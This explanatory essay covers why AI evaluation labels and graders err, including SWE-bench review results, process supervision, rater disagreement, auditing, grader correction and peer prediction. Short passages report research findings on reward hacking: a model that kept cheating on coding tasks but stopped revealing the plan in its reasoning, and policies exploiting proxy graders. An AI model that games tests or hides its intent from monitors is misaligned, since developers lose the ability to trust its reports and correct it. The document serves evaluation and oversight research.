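Even a complete set of outcomes can leave out something important. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems, each with tests that a fix has to pass. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, review 296 AI-written fixes. Most of these had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and weren't told which fixes came from AI.

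The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so they were evidently either strict or inconsistent. After adjusting for this, METR found that the reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes had untidy code, but others didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had one attempt without feedback, so current models may well do better.

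The maintainers are judges too, and some of their objections reflect taste. But whether a fix breaks other code is a question of fact, and by reading the code they noticed problems that the tests had missed. Rewarding a model only for passing those tests would not teach it to avoid these problems.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems that models often failed, covering 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. METR checked 27 problems and found a valid fix that had failed the tests on only one. Its rate may be lower because OpenAI concentrated on problems that models kept failing. A likely reason for the flaws, given in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, is that programmers write such tests to check one specific change,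 so the tests may not allow for other solutions.

### Judging the steps

Checking only the result can also reward a bad method. A model that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the answer is 1/3.

Suppose half of a model's solutions use a sound method that is right 95% of the time, and the other half use a bad method that is right 30% of the time. Of the solutions rewarded for a correct answer, 24% use the bad method. Training on enough varied problems should still favour the sound method, which is rewarded about three times as often. The bad method is a greater danger when it works almost as well in training but fails later.

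Process supervision addresses this by giving feedback on each step of a solution. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared it with outcome supervision on school maths problems. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers and required less labeling. To get correct reasoning as well, they needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with the right answer, their best method reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

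A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for training on people's labels in competition maths. They used reward models to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. A reward model trained on people's labels for individual steps chose a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers.

Rewarding correct final answers has nevertheless become a standard way to train models to reason. When the Chinese company DeepSeek described its R1 model in January 2025, it listed reward models that grade each step among its unsuccessful attempts. Its researchers had found it hard to define a step and to tell whether one was right, and they warned that the model being trained would learn to exploit the model grading its steps.

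Process supervision reintroduces an earlier judge unless a program can check every step, as in a formal proof. The judge may prefer a familiar method that fails to an unfamiliar one that works. A model can also learn to make its steps look better. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan.

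### Questions with no outcome

No test like running a program can show whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. On one view, agreement among well-informed people is part of what makes an answer to such a question correct. The philosopher David Hume argued in 1757 that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, by which he meant perceptive, practiced people who can compare many works and have put aside their prejudices. If nearly everyone who understands the language and the occasion finds the letter cold, it is hard to see what other fact could show that they are wrong.

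Agreement among judges therefore has an authority here that it lacks on the question about the empty list. But the judges still have to be well informed and read the letter for themselves, so an annotator who missed an allusion or copied a colleague adds nothing. It is also hard to say who counts as a good critic. If a company hires only people who agree with its researchers, it makes the researchers' taste the standard before any judging begins.

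Factual labels can't replace this kind of judgment. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes training a model to predict facts from training it to predict how people judge those facts. For example, a label might record that a dog in a photograph is baring its teeth, but someone still has to decide whether the dog breaks a building's rule against aggressive pets.

Well-informed people sometimes continue to disagree, and many researchers think labels should preserve that disagreement. If 51% of people call one comment toxic and 95% call another toxic, a majority vote labels both toxic. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) used simulations based on real ratings to estimate how many people should rate each item. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten. When only the majority's answer mattered, rating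 more items was generally better than adding raters per item. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

Recording a disagreement doesn't settle how a chatbot should respond to it, and training on a reward model can still make the policy nearly always do what only a modest majority prefers. Some disagreements also aren't worth preserving, such as when 40% of annotators think a function returns zero on an empty list but it actually fails.

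A single person may also find more than one answer reasonable, but most rating tasks require them to choose one, which hides important differences. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters for a "response set" of every answer they consider defensible.

Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and 60% say it isn't. All of them might be sure of their answers. Or 80% might think either answer is reasonable and choose at random, while the other 20% are sure the comment isn't toxic. "Toxic" is a reasonable answer to 40% of raters in the first case and 80% in the second. A filter that removes anything at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should therefore keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases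 unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right.

This can lead a developer to choose the wrong model grader. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight graders on 11 tasks and compared different ways of choosing among them. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first when they measured agreement with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh. When they used response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about what to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. But the datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer, and the size of the effect depends on that assumption.

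The paper's simplest recommendation is to add a "maybe" option and explain when to use it. Where that isn't possible, developers can collect response sets for a small sample and use them to adjust the rest. In the experiments, 100 items rated both ways worked almost as well as a full set. The method is meant for questions with several defensible answers. On a factual question, annotators who share a misconception may put the wrong answer in their response sets and leave out the right one.

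## How can inherited errors be found and corrected?

If annotators share a misconception, a developer needs information beyond their labels to find it, however the labels were collected. A sensible first step is therefore to work out where each label came from.

### Tracing the answer key

A developer can record who supplied each label, which guidelines they followed, whether they saw a model's suggestion first, and whether anyone checked the label against an outcome. Two judges whose labels come from the same source are not independent checks on each other. In the invented case of the empty list, all the support for "Yes, it returns zero" traces back to one researcher's opinion.

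*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which tests graders of code quality on 54 directories of code, is unusually open about where its answer key came from. Human experts scored 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated against the experts scored the other 39, so agreement with the key is mostly agreement with a model. Suppose a grader matches 37 of the model's 39 labels but only 10 of the experts' 15. It agrees with 87% of the whole key but 67% of the experts' labels. A developer who has recorded the source of each label can report both figures without extra work.

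Tracing shows where judges could share an error, but not whether they do. It also works poorly for language models, because developers rarely publish everything a model learned from, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to find an inherited error is to draw items at random, establish the right answers without relying on the earlier judges, and compare. For code this can mean running it, and for a factual claim it can mean going back to the original record. If an error affects a share $f$ of items, the chance that a sample of $n$ items includes at least one case is

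$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With $f = 0.05$ and $n = 59$, the chance is 95%. But one wrong label can look like a slip, so a developer may need to see several to recognise a pattern.

| Share of items with the error | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one case | Sample for a 95% chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,294 |

If an audit of 59 items finds no errors, that is decent evidence that errors affect less than 5% of items. But an audit of this size has a more than 50% chance of missing an error that affects 1% of items. These figures assume that the auditor always recognises the error. An auditor who notices it only half the time needs to check 119 items to get the same evidence about the 5% level.

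Measuring how often a judge is wrong takes more labels than finding a single mistake. If a judge is about 80% accurate, a developer needs labels for about 246 randomly chosen items to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points. Because labels from experts such as clinicians are expensive, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues studied how many human annotations it takes to assess a model grader in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*.

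Part of an audit has to cover items on which all the judges agreed, because an error they all share can appear only there. Auditing only the items on which they disagree would save money, and at least one judge is wrong about each of those, but it would miss every shared error. A developer with a specific suspicion can do much better than random sampling by checking the answers it suspects. For example, if a tenth of all answers sound confident and half of those have the wrong label, checking five confident answers gives a 97% chance of finding at least one mistake.

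The choice of auditor matters as much as the size of the sample. Suppose a company's guidelines tell annotators to prefer a direct answer to a hedged one, and the experts who wrote the guidelines audit the labels. They will catch annotators who misapplied the rule. But if an annotator followed it and preferred a wrong answer, "Yes, it returns zero", to a correct but hedged one, "it probably fails", the experts will mark the label as correct. They could find the mistake by running the function, but not by comparing more labels with the guidelines, because the mistake is in the guidelines.

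### Correcting a grader's average

Once an audit has measured how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, a developer can correct the grader's overall score. Let $\theta$ be the true share of correct answers. The grader's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of incorrect answers it rejects. It also accepts a share $1-q_0$ of the incorrect answers, so the share it accepts overall is

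$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction in Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and accepts 69% of answers, the true rate is $0.39/0.6$, or 65%. This grader overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates it for better models. It also shrinks the differences between models. A model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 66%.

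The correction makes the result less certain. The developer has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labeled answers, and dividing by 0.6 enlarges any error in the numerator. Suppose the grader scores 1,000 answers, and people have labeled 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to measure its error rates. The raw score of 69% has a 95% margin of about 3 points, which excludes the true value of 65%. The corrected score is centred on the right value, but its margin is 9.5 points. Having people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the model, with no grader, would give a margin of 6.6 points.

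Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested real graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's choices between chatbots' answers. A sufficiently accurate grader can beat human-only evaluation that uses the same number of human labels, but none of the graders they tested was accurate enough.

The method is more attractive when the developer can reuse the 200 labels for many models. The models can differ in how often they are right, but the method assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same. In Li's study of coding agents, the error rates changed, and the correction made the estimates worse. If the error rates depend on something visible, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the estimates for short and long answers separately and then averaging them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the grader's error rates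 into its estimate and lets them vary between groups of answers. Each group then needs its own labels.

Any of these corrections can remove a known bias from an average, but they can't correct a set of training labels because they don't identify which verdicts were wrong. They also can't remove a bias that the grader shares with whoever supplied the labels. If both accept the same confidently worded false answers, the measured specificity will be too high and the correction too small.

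### Combining a few true labels with many grader scores

A developer who labels some answers from the model under test doesn't have to assume that the grader's error rates are stable. Suppose a grader accepts 69% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200, it accepts 70%, but only 66% are correct according to a trusted check. The grader seems to overstate this model's accuracy by four points, so the corrected estimate is 65%. This method is called prediction-powered inference. A refined version gives the grader's scores less weight when they are poor predictors of correctness. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the trusted labels alone.

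Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many true labels this can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the truth, then even with unlimited grader scores, each true label is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone. They prove that no other unbiased method does better with the same randomly sampled data. For the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, $\rho^2$ is 0.38, so 200 true labels do the work of about 324. The margin falls from 6.6 points to 5.2.

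A grader that is right no more often than the model it grades can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most a factor of two. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a grader catches all ten failures but also rejects ten good answers. The grader's verdicts are 90% accurate, but half of its rejections are mistakes. In this case, using the grader reduces the number of true labels needed by a factor of 1.8.

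A grader that usually agrees with the truth may still save nothing. If a model is right 95% of the time, a grader that accepts 95% of its answers at random will agree with the truth about 90% of the time and have no average bias, but its scores will give no information about which answers are right.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on a large multiple-choice test and MT-Bench, using a model's yes-or-no verdicts reduced the number of true labels needed by less than a factor of two, and often by much less, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The reduction can be larger where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades could cut the number needed by up to a factor of four.

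This limits the use of graders for new models that are better than any available grader, which is where developers might want them most. Halving the number of expert labels is still worthwhile if each label takes a doctor an hour.

### Paying judges without knowing the answers

A company that can't afford many true labels can still change what it pays annotators for. Peer prediction pays a judge according to other judges' answers, with a formula meant to make honest work the most profitable choice. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) bases the payment for a yes-or-no verdict on how often two judges agree on the same item, minus how often their verdicts match across different items.

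For example, 90% of the comments on a website are acceptable, and two annotators who read them carefully are each right 90% of the time, independently. They agree on 82% of comments. One annotator's verdict on a comment also matches the other's verdict on a different comment 70% of the time, simply because both usually say "acceptable". Each earns $0.82 - 0.70 = 0.12$ per comment. Two annotators who mark everything as acceptable without reading match 100% of the time in both comparisons and earn nothing. If the company paid for plain agreement, the lazy pair would earn 1 per comment and the careful pair 0.82. (The new payment is the top line of Cohen's kappa.)

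Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work by every judge is an equilibrium, meaning no judge can gain by changing alone. No other equilibrium rewards the judges more. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to questions with more than two possible answers.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof assumes that a judge who makes no effort can only guess. In practice, lazy judges can coordinate on something they all see at a glance, such as the length of an essay. Suppose half of a set of answers are true and half sound confident, with no connection between the two. Careful judges who are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of answers, and their verdicts on different answers match half the time, so they earn $0.82 - 0.50 = 0.32$ per answer. Judges who mark every confident answer as true and the rest as false agree on every answer,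 and their verdicts on different answers also match half the time, so they earn $1 - 0.50 = 0.50$ for much less work.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that every general-purpose payment rule that uses only the judges' reports has this weakness in some situations. Such a rule cannot distinguish the signal the company wants from another signal that all the judges can see.

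They suggest checking some items at random against a trusted evaluation and paying a fixed amount for the rest. In the example, suppose the company applies the same formula to the checked answers but compares each annotator with a checker who is always right. A careful annotator then earns $0.90 - 0.50 = 0.40$ per checked answer, and one who judges by tone earns nothing. If careful reading takes effort the annotator values at 0.10 per answer, it is worthwhile when the company checks more than 25% of answers, whatever the other annotators do.

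Using peer prediction on the unchecked answers increases the number of checks needed. If the company checks a share $c$ of answers, a careful group earns $0.40c + 0.32(1-c) - 0.10$ per answer, and a group that goes by tone earns $0.50(1-c)$. The careful group earns more only when $c$ is above 48%. Below that, all the annotators would be better off if everyone went by tone. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, none of the general-purpose peer-prediction rules they knew of reduces the number of checks needed to make honest work the best outcome for everyone.

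Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed simple random checking as "very wasteful of effort". The two papers count costs differently, as Gao and colleagues count only the checks and treat the rewards as free. That makes sense for students' grades but less sense for a company that pays wages. The checks can also expose a mistake that every annotator makes sincerely, which is useful to a company worried about inherited errors.

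Peer prediction can catch random clicking and constant answers, but not a mistake that annotators sincerely share. An annotator who knows better may still earn more by repeating the mistake. Checks by a trusted person have the same weakness if that person makes the mistake too.

### Peer prediction with language models

Annotators can now agree with little effort by copying a chatbot's answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to this problem. The company has a language model label the same items and groups them by the model's label. Within each group, it compares annotators' verdicts on the same item and on different items. If two annotators copy that model, their verdicts on the comments it called toxic match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Annotators who notice something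 the model missed can still earn a positive score.

This method was the most robust of those Zhang and colleagues compared in tests on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheaters. To use it, the company must guess which model the annotators are copying, or at least choose one that gives similar answers. The method is designed for annotators who copy on some items and work honestly on others. Detecting more elaborate cheating, such as forming an opinion and then blending it with the chatbot's, may still require many checks against the truth. A developer could use the same method with confident tone as the cue, but only if they already suspected that tone was a problem.

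In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, the judges are themselves language models. A small "expert" model predicts one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The other model's score is the improvement in the prediction:

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

where $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ is the one being predicted. The idea is that a truthful, informative answer should help to predict what others will write, including their mistakes.

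The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and the method used no correct answers. Using a model with 7 billion parameters as an ordinary grader worked less well.

The deceptive models in these results were instructed or specially trained to deceive, and the other models were mostly honest. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the models were deceptive, though the scoring often worked better with a smaller expert. Across groups of questions, the correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Training on the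 general knowledge scores might therefore make a model less accurate.

The choice of expert matters too. In another test, scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert correlated negatively with correctness. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so even this method benefits from some true labels.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes a related method in which one model generates answers and several others evaluate them, without any training. The method improved factual accuracy, but so far it applies only to factual questions.

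### Screening graders before experts see them

Some faults in a grader are obvious even without correct answers to compare against. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes checks developed while building an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five graders scored 1,200 answers from two small models on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety. The researchers looked for missing or constant scores, compared the graders with one another, and tested whether any grader favoured models related to it.

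One check used 35 answers that had reached a length limit. Nearly all of them ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text, so a good grader should have marked them down. Four graders gave these answers much lower scores for relevance, but Granite-4.2-30B rated them almost as relevant as the rest (0.98 compared with 0.99). GPT-6.1 Sol scored them slightly higher than the rest for completeness. In four of the six groups of 200 answers, GPT-6.1 Sol had also given every answer full marks for following instructions, so those scores couldn't be used to tell the answers apart.

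The comparison between graders is harder to interpret. One commercial grader reported invented claims that none of the others did. It could have been wrong, or the only one to detect them.

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both the training answers and the reference answers for the coach, and no dental expert checked them. The graders were told to use the reference answers when scoring correctness. If a reference answer contained a clinical mistake, a coach that repeated it could score well with all five graders. DeShong and colleagues say that graders can agree while sharing a bias, and they propose a final comparison with experts, which they have not yet done. Their checks seem a good way to avoid wasting experts' time on broken graders, but passing them is little evidence that a grader is right.

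### Adjusting for harsh and lenient raters

Educational testing has long adjusted scores for differences in how harsh raters are. Suppose a harsh rater gives one model's summary 5 out of 7, and a lenient rater gives another model's summary 6. If the harsh rater scored 1.5 points lower on a set of summaries they both rated, the first summary is probably better.

The many-facet Rasch model makes this kind of adjustment for all the raters at once. As set out by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, it is

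$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log of the odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$ on criterion $i$. The odds rise with the output's quality, $\theta_n$, and fall with the criterion's difficulty, $\delta_i$, and the rater's severity, $\rho_j$. The threshold $\tau_{jk}$ allows for raters who avoid the ends of the scale. To estimate these parameters, the developer needs raters who score some of the same outputs.

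The researchers applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries for OpenAI. T5 had the highest average score of the summarising models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above T5 and summaries written by people. One of the two had received many of its ratings from unusually severe raters.

The new ranking is less certain than it looks. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source of summaries, so a score of zero may represent different levels of quality for different sources. They describe the analysis as a proof of concept.

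The adjustment can't detect an error that all the raters share. If every rater scores confident answers a point too high, no rater looks lenient compared with the others, and the extra point becomes part of the model's estimate of the answers' quality.

### Repairing a reward during training

The methods so far mostly improve labels or scores based on them. A developer may also need to repair a reward model while a policy is learning to exploit it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a policy on a cheap "proxy" grader for a while, then ask an expert to comment on the policy's latest answers. They use the comments to update the proxy before training continues.

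The researchers tested this on two tasks that have no simple check. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI safety. Stronger Claude models served as the expert. The researchers compared each method with training directly on the expert's scores and measured how much of that training's improvement the method recovered.

| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
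|---|---|---|
| Proxy without updates | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback added to the proxy's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy retrained on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Retraining the proxy worked well on both tasks, but changing its instructions did not help with the experiment plans, where it was already fairly good. The expert's written reasons were important because, unlike a low score, a written comment can explain what is wrong with a story. When the researchers trained a proxy for the stories only on the expert's numerical scores, the policy learned to exploit it within 200 training steps after every update.

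Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, which is probably more consistent than a person. They also measured success by the expert's own scores. The updates can correct a proxy that has drifted from the expert, but not the expert's own mistakes.
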